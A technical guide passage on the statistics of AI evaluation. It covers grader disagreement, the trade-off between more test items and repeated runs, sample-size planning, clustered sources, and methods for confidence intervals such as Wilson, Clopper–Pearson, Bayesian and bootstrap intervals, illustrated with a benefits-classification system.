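Graders tend to disagree most where the marking rules leave room for judgement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 language models marked the same Thai bar-exam answers. They all agreed where the rules were explicit. On points the rules did not cover, the examiners split two to one, and 22 of the 26 models came close to the majority's marks. A grader chosen because it agrees with most experts can therefore give marks only to answers that fit the majority's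 reading of the rules, even when other readings are defensible.

An auditor should decide how to settle disagreements before anyone sees the results. Two experts can mark each output independently, without knowing the grader's verdict, and a third can decide when they differ. If the benefit rules allow two categories for an application, the answer key should list both as correct. If nobody can settle an application, the auditor should keep it in the records. If the score excludes such applications, the auditor should report how many there were.

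The auditor can also show how much the disagreements affect measured accuracy. Suppose two experts both accept 176 of 200 outputs, both reject 14 and split on 10. Accuracy on this sample is 88% if all the disputed outputs count as wrong and 93% if they all count as right. Giving each disputed output half a mark yields 90.5%, the chance that one of the two experts, picked at random, would accept a randomly chosen output. PPI works with half marks too, but the auditor should then state that the figure measures acceptance by experts, because those ten outputs may have no single right answer.

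## Choosing how many test items and how many repeated runs

The main test uses 500 applications with five runs each. The testers could instead have used the same 2,500 runs to sort 2,500 applications once each. To choose between such plans, they need to know how much of the score's uncertainty comes from the selection of applications and how much from the system's inconsistency. The calculations below again assume a fixed prompt and error-free marking.

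### How items and runs affect the standard error

The variance of a test score has two parts, the between-item variance σ_b² and the within-item variance σ_w². Averaging R runs per item divides the second part by R, and averaging N independent items divides both parts by N, so

Var(score) = (σ_b² + σ_w²/R)/N

In the running example, σ_b² is 0.0486 and σ_w² is 0.0165. They add up to 0.93 × 0.07, or 0.0651.

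| Applications | Runs each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.14 points |
| 500 | 5 | 1.02 points |
| 500 | Unlimited | 0.99 points |
| 2,500 | 1 | 0.51 points |

Four extra runs per application reduce the standard error by about a tenth. Spending those 2,000 runs on new applications more than halves it.

If the total number of runs is fixed at B = N × R, for N items run R times each, the variance of the mean score is σ_b²/N + σ_w²/B, where σ_b² is the between-item variance and σ_w² is the within-item variance. Only the first term depends on how testers divide the runs. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, conclude that testers should use as many items as they can before repeating any. In their example, with a budget of 400 runs and a between-item variance five times the within-item variance, testing 100 items four times each gives a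 standard error 68% lower than testing 10 items 40 times each. The paper also gives a simpler formula that divides the variance of a single result by the total number of runs, which wrongly treats all the runs as independent.

All these figures are for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the between-item term disappears, so the variance is σ_w²/(NR) and the main test has a standard error of only 0.26 points.

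### Estimating the two variances with a pilot

Two tests with the same average accuracy can have very different variances. NIST found that a group of language models scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on each question in the tables set, but their results differed more from question to question than in the logic set.

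Testers can estimate both variances from a pilot, a small test with at least two runs per item. For each item i, they calculate p̂_i, the share of its R runs that were right. Then

σ_w² ≈ the average of p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) × R/(R − 1)

σ_b² ≈ s² − σ_w²/R

where s² is the sample variance of the shares p̂_i. The factor R/(R − 1) is needed because a few runs tend to understate how much the results vary. The subtraction is needed because the shares differ between items partly through luck in the runs.

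Suppose the testers run 100 applications three times each. The system gets 90 of them right every time, four right twice, one right once and five wrong every time, for an accuracy of 93%. Only the five applications with mixed results add to the within-item variance. Each adds 2/9 × 3/2 = 1/3, and dividing the total by 100 gives a within-item variance of 0.0167. The sample variance of each application's share of correct runs is 0.0545, and subtracting 0.0167/3 leaves a between-item variance of 0.049. Both estimates are close to the values in the example.

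These estimates are also rough. With five mixed results among 100 applications, the 95% confidence interval for the within-item variance runs from about 0.005 to 0.038. The plan for a single-run test does not depend on the relative sizes of the within-item and between-item variances, because they always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. The testers need the pilot mainly to decide whether repeated runs are worthwhile.

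Testers can use fewer runs by repeating only some of the items. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks and a budget of 1,100 outputs. They run every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, choosing all the runs before seeing any results. If the paired runs rarely disagree, the skipped runs probably would not have changed the score much. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, this design produced narrower intervals than spreading the same number of outputs at random in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%. Those intervals cover only a fixed set of tasks and planned runs. But testers estimating generalized accuracy can use the same design as a pilot, because half the share of disagreeing pairs estimates the within-item variance.

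The pilot should also vary anything else that will vary in the real test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed a safety test in which language models graded the answers. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements between graders about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Using three graders and three prompts cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three graders and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much as the original test and reduced the error by only a further 5%.

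### How many items a claim needs

Suppose the provider wants to show that the system is at least 92% accurate, and its true accuracy is 93%. The provider accepts a 5% risk of passing a system that is only 92% accurate, and wants the test to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing the 93% system.

To keep the first risk at 5%, the observed score has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above 92%. To pass 80% of the time, the true accuracy has to be another 0.842 standard errors above that line. The 1-point gap between 92% and 93% must therefore equal 2.487 standard errors, so the standard error can be at most 0.40 points. Putting this into the variance formula gives

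N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (σ_b² + σ_w²/R)/0.01²

The test needs about 4,000 applications with one run each, or about 3,200 with five runs each. The second plan increases the total from about 4,000 runs to about 16,000.

The main test is far too small for this purpose. With 500 applications and five runs each, a system with a true accuracy of 93% would pass only about 25% of the time. A provider can solve this by collecting more applications or declaring a lower accuracy. The table shows how many applications the test needs for different declared accuracies if the true accuracy is 93%.

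| Declared accuracy | Applications, one run each | Applications, five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 4,030 | 3,210 |
| 91% | 1,010 | 800 |
| 90% | 450 | 360 |

Doubling the gap between the true and declared accuracy reduces the number of applications needed to a quarter. If the declared figure equals the true accuracy, the system will pass only 5% of the time, however large the test. A provider that expects 93% accuracy and can test only 500 applications would do better to declare 90%.

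A test can be smaller if it only has to estimate accuracy, not prove that accuracy exceeds a threshold. For a margin of error of ±2 points at 95% confidence, the testers need about 625 applications with one run each, or about 500 with five runs each. For ±1 point, they need about four times as many. These numbers count only usable applications, so the testers should draw some extra.

### How much repetition can narrow an interval

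Repeating runs reduces only the within-item part of the variance, so there is a limit to what it can achieve. The ratio between the variance with one run and the variance with unlimited runs is

1 + σ_w²/σ_b²

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, call this the variance ceiling. They measured it by giving 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts per problem and five runs per prompt, or 15,840 runs in total. An online judge tested every program automatically. Two models had inconsistent settings, so the summary figures cover the other 14.

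The median ceiling was 1.34, the same as in the benefits example. An interval's width depends on the square root of the variance, so even unlimited runs could narrow the median model's interval by at most 14%. The largest possible reduction was 23% for Gemini 3 Flash, whose results varied most and whose ceiling was 1.71, and 2% for Qwen-Turbo, the most consistent model. More runs helped so little because a model usually got the same result on a problem in every run. On average, all five runs agreed on about 80% of the problems.

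The ceiling shifted by a median of only 0.05 between the two prompts, but it could be very different on other tests. Zhou and colleagues used one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, which is lower than many studies use. A higher temperature would probably make the runs less consistent. A test with more problems of medium difficulty would also have a higher ceiling, because runs vary most when the chance of success is near 50%. The problems were the most recent ones on a public website, not a random sample from a defined population.

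Repeated runs can narrow the interval much more for agents. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents up to 64 times on each question and calculated the intraclass correlation, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²), which is 1 divided by the variance ceiling. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. Compared with a single run, unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 45% at 0.30 and by 12% at 0.77. The 0.30 came from GPT-4o with web search on GAIA's hardest level, which has only 26 questions and on which its accuracy was only 6.6%.

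The first few runs provide most of the possible reduction in variance. In Miller's example, where the chances of a right answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, two runs per question reduce the variance by a third compared with one run. Four runs reduce it by half, six by five-ninths, and unlimited runs by two-thirds.

Some testers can reach this limit without repeated runs. If the system outputs the category immediately and the service provides token probabilities, Miller recommends scoring each item by the probability of the right answer. If the right answer for an application is "housing" and the system has a 66.5% chance of giving it, the item scores 0.665 instead of 0 or 1. The probabilities must be for the same temperature and other settings that customers use. This method does not work if the system reasons before it answers.

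### When extra runs are worth their cost

Comparing plans by the number of runs assumes that new items are free. For the benefits system, each new application needs experts to determine its correct category, which may cost much more than a run. Let c_item be the cost of preparing one item and c_run the cost of one run. A budget B then pays for B/(c_item + R × c_run) items, and the variance of the score becomes

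(σ_b² + σ_w²/R) × (c_item + R × c_run)/B

When this is multiplied out, only two terms depend on R. One, σ_b² × R × c_run, grows with more runs, and the other, σ_w² × c_item/R, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the cost-optimal number of runs:

R* = √(σ_w² × c_item/(σ_b² × c_run))

In the example, R* is 0.58 × √(c_item/c_run). If an application costs €10 to label and a run costs €0.10, the best number of runs per application is about six. If the system is an agent that costs €1 per run, the best number is about two. The next table shows what the testers could buy for €5,250, the cost of the main test at €0.10 per run.

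| Runs per application | Applications | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 1.12 points |
| 3 | 510 | 1.03 points |
| 5 | 500 | 1.02 points |
| 6 | 495 | 1.02 points |
| 20 | 437 | 1.06 points |

Three to six runs are about equally good, so the testers don't need precise cost estimates. Zhou and colleagues found a similarly flat curve. On their benchmark, five runs would be the best choice if a new problem cost roughly 70 to 90 times as much as a run. Using five runs would make the interval only 1.3% wider than the best plan's if that ratio were ten times higher, and 9% wider if it were ten times lower.

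Zhou and colleagues therefore think measuring the two variances is a better reason to repeat runs than improving precision. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per item. When they estimated the ceiling from two or three runs on half of the problems and compared the estimate with the other half, the average error was 0.18 to 0.27. This is large for a ceiling of 1.34, but the error was still 0.16 with five runs because the two halves contained different problems.

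Routinely repeating test items is wasteful when new ones are easy to get. Messing compared ways of using the same budget on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Running every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan based on a pilot, which added new questions until all 200 were in use and then added differently worded prompts.

### Comparing two systems on the same items

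Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, Wang found that variation between runs usually caused more uncertainty than the choice of questions. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question, the standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error due to variation between runs. These results seem to contradict the finding that repetition helps little, but Wang measured the difference between two models, whereas a declared accuracy figure describes only one system.

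When two systems answer the same questions, they tend to find the same ones difficult. An unusually easy set of questions raises both scores, and much of this effect disappears when testers subtract one score from the other. This is a paired comparison. If x_A and x_B are the chances that systems A and B get an item right, the between-item variance of the difference is

Var(x_A − x_B) = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)

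The covariance is large when the systems succeed and fail on similar items. The random variation across A's runs is independent of the variation across B's, so the within-item variances still add in full.

Suppose the provider compares two versions of the benefits system that both have the variances from the running example, and their chances of a right answer have a correlation of 0.9 across applications. The between-item variance of the difference is 2 × 0.0486 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.0097, and the within-item variance is 2 × 0.0165 = 0.033. The within-item variance is about a third of the between-item variance for one version's accuracy, but more than three times the between-item variance for the difference.

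| Standard error with 500 applications | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one version | 1.14 points | 1.02 points | 0.99 points |
| Difference between the versions | 0.92 points | 0.57 points | 0.44 points |

Five runs narrow the interval for the difference between two versions by 38%, compared with 11% for the accuracy of one version. An absolute claim, such as "at least 92% accurate", cannot benefit from pairing because an easy set of applications raises the system's score but not the 92% it is compared with. Both findings can therefore be true, and the right number of runs depends on whether the testers want to compare versions or check a declared figure.

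Temperature may also explain part of the gap. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, Wang found that the runs caused more uncertainty than the choice of questions at a temperature of 0.8, but less at 0.2. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, which is closer to the lower of these temperatures. A curve that Wang fitted to the spread of accuracy across questions implies that within-item variance is about half the total for a single model. Repetition could then narrow the interval for an absolute claim by up to 29%, about twice the median reduction that Zhou and colleagues found.

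Miller gives a sample-size formula for paired comparisons. To find a difference of δ in either direction, with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, testers need

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

Here ω² is the between-item variance of the difference, σ_A² and σ_B² are the within-item variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs. To detect a 1-point difference between the two versions, the provider would need about 3,350 applications with one run each, but only 1,280 with five runs each. This is a 62% reduction, compared with 20% for the absolute claim.

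Pairing and repetition cannot fully make up for a small test. Zhou and colleagues had every model answer the same 99 problems five times, but 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking were still too close to separate.

A provider may instead want to show that a change, such as compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, has made no important difference. Finding no significant difference in a small test is not enough to show this. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates how many items are needed to show equivalence within ±2 points with 80% power, assuming no true difference between the models. The median across benchmarks was 1,855 items. MMLU needed 2,164 and GPQA needed 749, even though GPQA is harder. In a paired test, the number depends mainly on how often one model is right and the other wrong, which question difficulty predicts poorly.

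### Items that share a source

The planning formula assumes items are independent, but items from the same source often resemble each other. Suppose the testers collect their 500 applications from 50 advice centres, ten from each. If one centre fills in forms unusually clearly, the system may do well on all ten of its applications.

The design effect measures how much this raises the variance. Suppose each source supplies m items, each item's score has variance σ², and the intraclass correlation between items from the same source is ρ. The sum of the m scores has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by mσ², the variance of the sum if the items were independent, gives

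design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.1, ten applications per centre give a design effect of 1.9. The standard error of the main test rises from 1.02 to 1.40 points, and the number of applications needed to support the 92% rises from 3,200 to about 6,100. The testers could avoid this by drawing applications at random from the full national list, even if some of the applicants used the same centre.

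The formula also shows why repeated runs add so little information. Five runs on one application form a group with m = 5 and, in the example, ρ = 0.0486/0.0651, or about 0.75. The design effect is about 4, so the 2,500 runs in the main test provide only about as much information as 625 independent runs.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect of shared sources on GSM-Symbolic, which creates arithmetic problems by changing the names and numbers in templates. Each test contained 100 problems, and a small mathematics model answered every problem 16 times.

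| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points |

With only ten templates, two tests of the same model could easily differ by 10 points. The intraclass correlation was 0.74, so extra variants of a template added little information. With 20 templates, doubling the problems from 100 to 200 would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. Testers who generate variants of existing benefit applications should therefore start from as many originals as possible.

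### Planning from earlier results

The design effect has to come from data that exist before the test. Qiu tested this approach by estimating ρ on 15 of the original questions behind the templates and predicting the results for the other 85. By the textbook formula, concentrating the test on ten templates should have multiplied the standard deviation by 2.77, but the measured factor was 3.52.

The formula fell short because it treats the supply of sources as unlimited. The test with 100 templates used a large share of those available, so different draws overlapped and their scores varied less than the formula predicts. A finite-population correction multiplies the variance from each stage of sampling without replacement by one minus the share drawn at that stage. With these corrections, the predicted factor was 3.49. The benefits test draws 500 of 40,000 applications, so the correction would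 reduce its standard error by less than 1%.

Qiu also used public results from SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 coding tasks come from 12 software projects. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks drawn at random. Results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical increase for 119 others to within 3%, and results from only three were nearly as accurate. Predictions for individual systems were less reliable because ρ differed between them. Choosing projects with equal probability also lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points because it gave small projects too much weight.

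A dedicated pilot can take more runs than the test it is meant to improve. The GSM-Symbolic pilot took 2,560 runs, while a single test took 1,600. Such a pilot makes sense only if the testers will use its estimates for many tests. Very small pilots are also unreliable. When the pilot used six original questions, most prediction errors for the ten-template test fell between −38% and +20%, compared with −11% to +16% when it used 15.

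The provider of the benefits system can avoid this cost by keeping the result of every run from earlier tests, together with the source of each application. The testers can then use these records to estimate the between-item variance, the within-item variance and the correlation within sources when they plan the next test. An update may make the system more or less consistent, so they should estimate all three again from the new results before they calculate the final interval.

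## Calculating the confidence interval

The accuracy claim drafted earlier for the benefits system used L and U for the ends of its confidence interval. Several methods can calculate their values, and depending on the method, the same 2,500 results can give ±0.5, ±1.0 or ±2.0 points. The right method depends on the number of items, whether runs or items belong to groups, and which accuracy the provider is claiming. If the grader is imperfect, the interval must also include the uncertainty of the grading correction.

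### The normal approximation

The 95% interval used so far, for single runs on n independent items with a share p right, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution.

The approximation fails when the test is small or the score is close to 100%. For 19 right answers out of 20, it gives an interval of 85.4% to 104.6%. For 20 out of 20, the standard error is zero and the interval is 100% to 100%, although 20 right answers can't prove that the system never makes a mistake. The formula estimates the spread from the observed score, so a lucky test produces both a high score and a narrow interval.

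### Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and beta intervals

The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the spread from each possible true accuracy θ. It contains every θ for which the observed score is at most 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error equal to √(θ(1 − θ)/n). Solving for θ gives

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. The centre of the interval lies slightly closer to 50% than the observed score, as if the test had about four extra items, half of them right. The Agresti–Coull interval does this literally: it adds two right and two wrong answers and then applies the normal formula. Both methods still assume independent items, and their coverage (the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true value) can fall slightly below 95% for some combinations of n and θ.

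The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If k of n answers are right, its lower end is the accuracy at which the chance of k or more right answers is 2.5%. Its upper end is the accuracy at which the chance of k or fewer is 2.5%. Software finds both from the beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1:

lower end = 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

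upper end = 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

If the items are independent, the interval has at least 95% coverage whatever the true accuracy is, but it is usually wider than necessary.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the tester considers plausible before the test. With a uniform prior, every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After k right and n − k wrong answers, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the 95% credible interval runs from its 2.5% quantile to its 97.5% quantile. Given the prior and the data, the true accuracy lies inside this interval with 95% probability, which can't be said of any single confidence interval.

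The prior can also make the interval misleading. A provider that starts from Beta(93, 7) in effect adds about 100 imaginary applications to the test data, 93 of them sorted correctly. An auditor should therefore use the uniform prior unless there is good evidence for another.

| Method | 465 of 500 right | 19 of 20 right | 20 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.8% to 95.2% | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |
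| Wilson | 90.4% to 94.9% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 90.4% to 95.1% | 75.1% to 99.9% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 90.4% to 94.9% | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

### How often the intervals contain the true accuracy

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared these methods by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, simulated 200 tests of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) for each accuracy, and repeated the experiment five times. With 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling a test's own results, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time,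 while Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide.

The simulation favored the Bayesian intervals because they used the same uniform prior that had generated the true accuracies, which guarantees that their coverage is correct on average. When Bowyer and colleagues generated the accuracies in other ways, the Bayesian intervals still generally covered at least as well as the normal intervals.

The normal interval also does much worse near 100% accuracy than its average coverage over all accuracies suggests. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, fixed the true accuracy at values from 50% to 95%. With high accuracy and fewer than 50 items, the normal interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. For example, with 20 items and a true accuracy of 95%, about 36% of tests contain no errors. Each of those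 tests gives a zero-width interval that misses the true accuracy, so coverage can't exceed 64%. In the same study, the coverage of Agresti–Coull intervals stayed around or above 95%.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores on 15 to 100 items, and advises against the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100 items. The choice of method hardly matters for the benefits test as a whole, where it moves each end of the interval by at most 0.4 points, but it matters more for groups within the test. If the system gets 85 of 100 disability applications right in a single run, the normal interval is 78.0% to 92.0% and the Wilson interval is 76.7% to 90.7%.

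Comparing two systems on the same small test needs a similar adjustment. Bonett and Price's method adds 1 to the number of items that only system A got right, 1 to the number that only B got right, and 2 to the total number of items, then applies the normal formula for a difference. If A alone is right on 3 of 50 items and B alone on 2, the unadjusted interval for A's advantage is −6.7 to +10.7 points, and the adjusted one is −8.0 to +11.9. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for such comparisons, but in Arawjo's simulations the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage.

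These formulas don't apply directly to metrics that aren't simple proportions of correct answers, such as F1, which combines precision and recall into a single score. Anglin adds four imaginary cases (a true positive, a false positive, a true negative and a false negative) before bootstrapping. In simulated tests of 30 to 100 cases, a tenth of them positive, the ordinary bootstrap's coverage rarely reached 90%. With the four extra cases, it was almost always about 95%.

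### When a test finds no errors

A perfect score still leaves room for a substantial error rate. If a system's true error rate is e, the chance of no errors in n independent items is (1 − e)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value that makes this chance 5%:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This bound is one-sided, since the tester only needs to know how high the error rate could be. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be about 3.7/n.

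Supporting a claim of at least 99% accuracy with n items and no errors requires 0.99^n to be at most 5%, so the provider needs at least 299 items. If it plans to tolerate one error, it needs 473 items, and if it plans to tolerate two, it needs 628. A claim of at least 99.9% accuracy requires 2,995 items without an error.

A good system can easily fail such a test. A system with a true accuracy of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of handling all 299 items correctly, and even one with 99.9% accuracy has only a 74% chance. Repeated runs cannot replace additional items. Five correct runs on each of 60 applications make 300 correct runs, but they support a generalized accuracy of only about 95% because they cover only 60 different cases.

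### The mistake of treating runs as items

The most common mistake in tests with repeated runs is to count every run as an independent item. The table compares the result of this mistake for the main test with the correct calculations, which use the test's between-item variance (0.0486) and within-item variance (0.0165).

| Calculation | Variance of the score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
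| 2,500 independent runs (wrong) | 0.0651/2,500 | 0.51 points | 92.0% to 94.0% (±1.0) |
| Generalized accuracy | (0.0486 + 0.0165/5)/500 | 1.02 points | 91.0% to 95.0% (±2.0) |
| Benchmark accuracy | 0.0165/2,500 | 0.26 points | 92.5% to 93.5% (±0.5) |

The pooled interval is half the correct width for new applications and twice the correct width for the 500 tested ones. It would contain the generalized accuracy in only about 67% of repeated tests.

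Zhou and colleagues found nearly the same factors in their repeated tests of programming models. The pooled interval was typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. In simulated tests that resembled the results of three of the models, pooled intervals contained the generalized accuracy 60% to 72% of the time and the benchmark accuracy almost always.

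For generalized accuracy, the tester can avoid the mistake without estimating the two variances separately. The tester scores each application by the share of its five runs that were right, which can be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The standard error is the standard deviation of these 500 scores divided by √500. In the example, that is 0.228/22.4, or 1.02 percentage points. The formula p(1 − p)/n would be wrong here because it applies only when every score is either 0 or 1.

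The tester can also use the Wilson formula with an effective sample size, which is the number of independent single runs that would give the same precision:

n_eff = p(1 − p)/Var(score)

The effective sample size here is 0.0651/0.000104, or about 627, which gives a Wilson interval of 90.7% to 94.7%. Rounded to whole percentages, both methods give L = 91% and U = 95% for the drafted claim. The declared 92% lies inside the interval.

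The interval for benchmark accuracy can be too narrow if very few applications have mixed results, because the estimate of the within-item variance depends on those applications. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the interval's coverage ranged from 91% to 95% and was lowest for the most consistent model.

### Clustered standard errors

Items that share a source need a further correction. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of items in the same source:

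SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

SE₀ is the standard error that assumes independent items, s_ic is the score of item i from source c, and s̄ is the overall average. If two items from one source both score above average, or both below, the product of their deviations from s̄ is positive and increases the standard error. If scores within sources are unrelated, these products roughly cancel.

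The calculation is easier to do by hand this way. For each source, the tester adds up how far its items are above or below the average and squares the total. The tester then sums these squares over all sources, takes the square root and divides by n. With an average of 93%, an advice centre with ten right answers out of ten contributes (10 − 9.3)² = 0.49, and one with eight out of ten contributes (8 − 9.3)² = 1.69.

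Miller used Anthropic's models to measure the effect on three tests. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM includes each arithmetic problem in ten languages.

| Test | Questions | Sources | Standard error assuming independence | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
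| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The ratio is the square root of the design effect, so we can use it to estimate roughly how similar the results were for questions from the same source. If all the sources in each test were the same size, the intraclass correlations would be about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. DROP has both more questions per source and more similar results within each source, so ignoring the grouping would make its interval a third of the correct width.

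Clustered standard errors assume that the sources are numerous and independent of each other. With few sources, the estimate of how much they differ is unreliable. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with groups of related questions, the clustered normal interval contained the true value less often than it should have. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage, but the simulated data came from exactly the model that method assumed.

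Anglin describes a simpler remedy, which is to reduce the effective sample size for the uncertainty about the sources:

n* = n_eff × (1.96/t)²

Here t is the 97.5% quantile of the t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of sources minus one, which is 2.01 for 50 sources and 2.78 for five. The tester then uses n* in the Wilson or Agresti–Coull formula. In the earlier example of 50 advice centres, where the standard error was 1.40 points, n_eff is 330 and n* is 314, so the Wilson interval is 89.6% to 95.3%.

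Anglin tested this on simulated texts by 5 to 50 people, with an average accuracy of 90% and an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the Agresti–Coull interval had coverage of 93.0% using n_eff and 94.7% using n*. Coverage stayed about right across the sample sizes, though small samples could be harder to handle if the correlation were stronger.

### The two-level bootstrap

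A bootstrap imitates repeated tests by drawing new datasets from the results the tester already has. It can handle groups and complicated scores without a formula for the standard error, provided that the resampling follows the way the data arose. For the main test, Zhou and colleagues' procedure would work as follows:

1. Draw 500 applications at random from the 500 tested ones, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
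2. For each application drawn, draw five of its five runs, again with replacement.
3. Calculate the average accuracy of these 2,500 results.
4. Repeat the first three steps 2,000 times and take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the averages.

This gives an interval for generalized accuracy. To get one for benchmark accuracy, the tester keeps the 500 applications fixed and resamples only the runs. With five runs, that interval is about 11% too narrow.

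Resampling at the wrong level can make a confidence interval almost useless. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) examines agents that operate ordinary software, using tests with several scenarios, several configurations of each scenario, and several runs. In its simulations, resampling only the runs produced intervals that contained the true overall score 17% of the time. Resampling the configurations as well raised this coverage to 56%, and resampling all three levels raised it to 95%.

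The two-level bootstrap counts some of the variation between runs twice. The average for each application already contains random variation from its five runs, and step 2 adds more. In the main test, this widens the interval by only about 2.5%. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations with 99 problems, the two-level version had coverage of 95% to 96%, compared with 93% to 95% for resampling only the problems.

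The extra width can be much larger when groups are small and the results within them vary a lot. With three texts per person and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, double counting would widen the interval by about 22%, which explains why Anglin found the two-level bootstrap's intervals too wide in that case. With about 30 texts per person, the two-level bootstrap worked better than resampling people alone. For 20 people, coverage was 94.7% when resampling both people and texts, and 91.7% when resampling only people. Both methods included an added imaginary person with one right and one wrong answer.

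A bootstrap can also fail completely when there are few sources, as Qiu found by resampling whole templates of arithmetic problems and whole software projects.

| Test | Sources | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, 100 problems | 50 templates | 97% |
| | 20 templates | 93% |
| | 10 templates | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks | 8 projects | 91% |
| | 4 projects | 82% |
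| | 2 projects | 53% |
| | 1 project | 0% |

With a single project, every resample contains the same 40 tasks, so the interval has zero width. With two, the resamples reflect only the difference between those two projects.

Qiu corrects the interval by estimating the intraclass correlation ρ from other data, such as earlier tests, and multiplying the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. For ten templates with ten problems each, this raised the standard error from 3.4 to 9.4 points, close to the 9.2 points by which scores actually varied. Coverage for mean accuracy rose to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated versions of both benchmarks. The correction did not work for the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts, where coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten.

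The benefits provider could face this problem if its applications came from only five advice centres, 100 from each. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be 3.4 points. If earlier tests had reliably established that correlation, the interval would be about ±6.6 points. If the tester had to estimate it from the five centres alone, using the t-distribution would widen the interval to about ±9.3 points.

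### Mixed regression models

The methods so far use only the scores of one system and make few assumptions about the items. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) can give a narrower interval by describing how difficulty varies across items. A simple version has the same form as the earlier model for prompts, with systems in their place:

log(p_ij/(1 − p_ij)) = a_j − b_i

where p_ij is the chance that system j gets item i right, a_j is the system's ability and b_i is the item's difficulty. The model treats the difficulties as random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. "Mixed" refers to this combination of fixed quantities, the abilities, with random ones.

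To estimate generalized accuracy, the tester averages the predicted chance of a correct answer over the distribution of difficulties. Using the chance for an item of average difficulty instead would be wrong. If the standard deviation of the difficulties is 3, a system with a 99.5% chance on an item of average difficulty has an overall accuracy of about 93%, because hard items lower the average much more than easy ones raise it.

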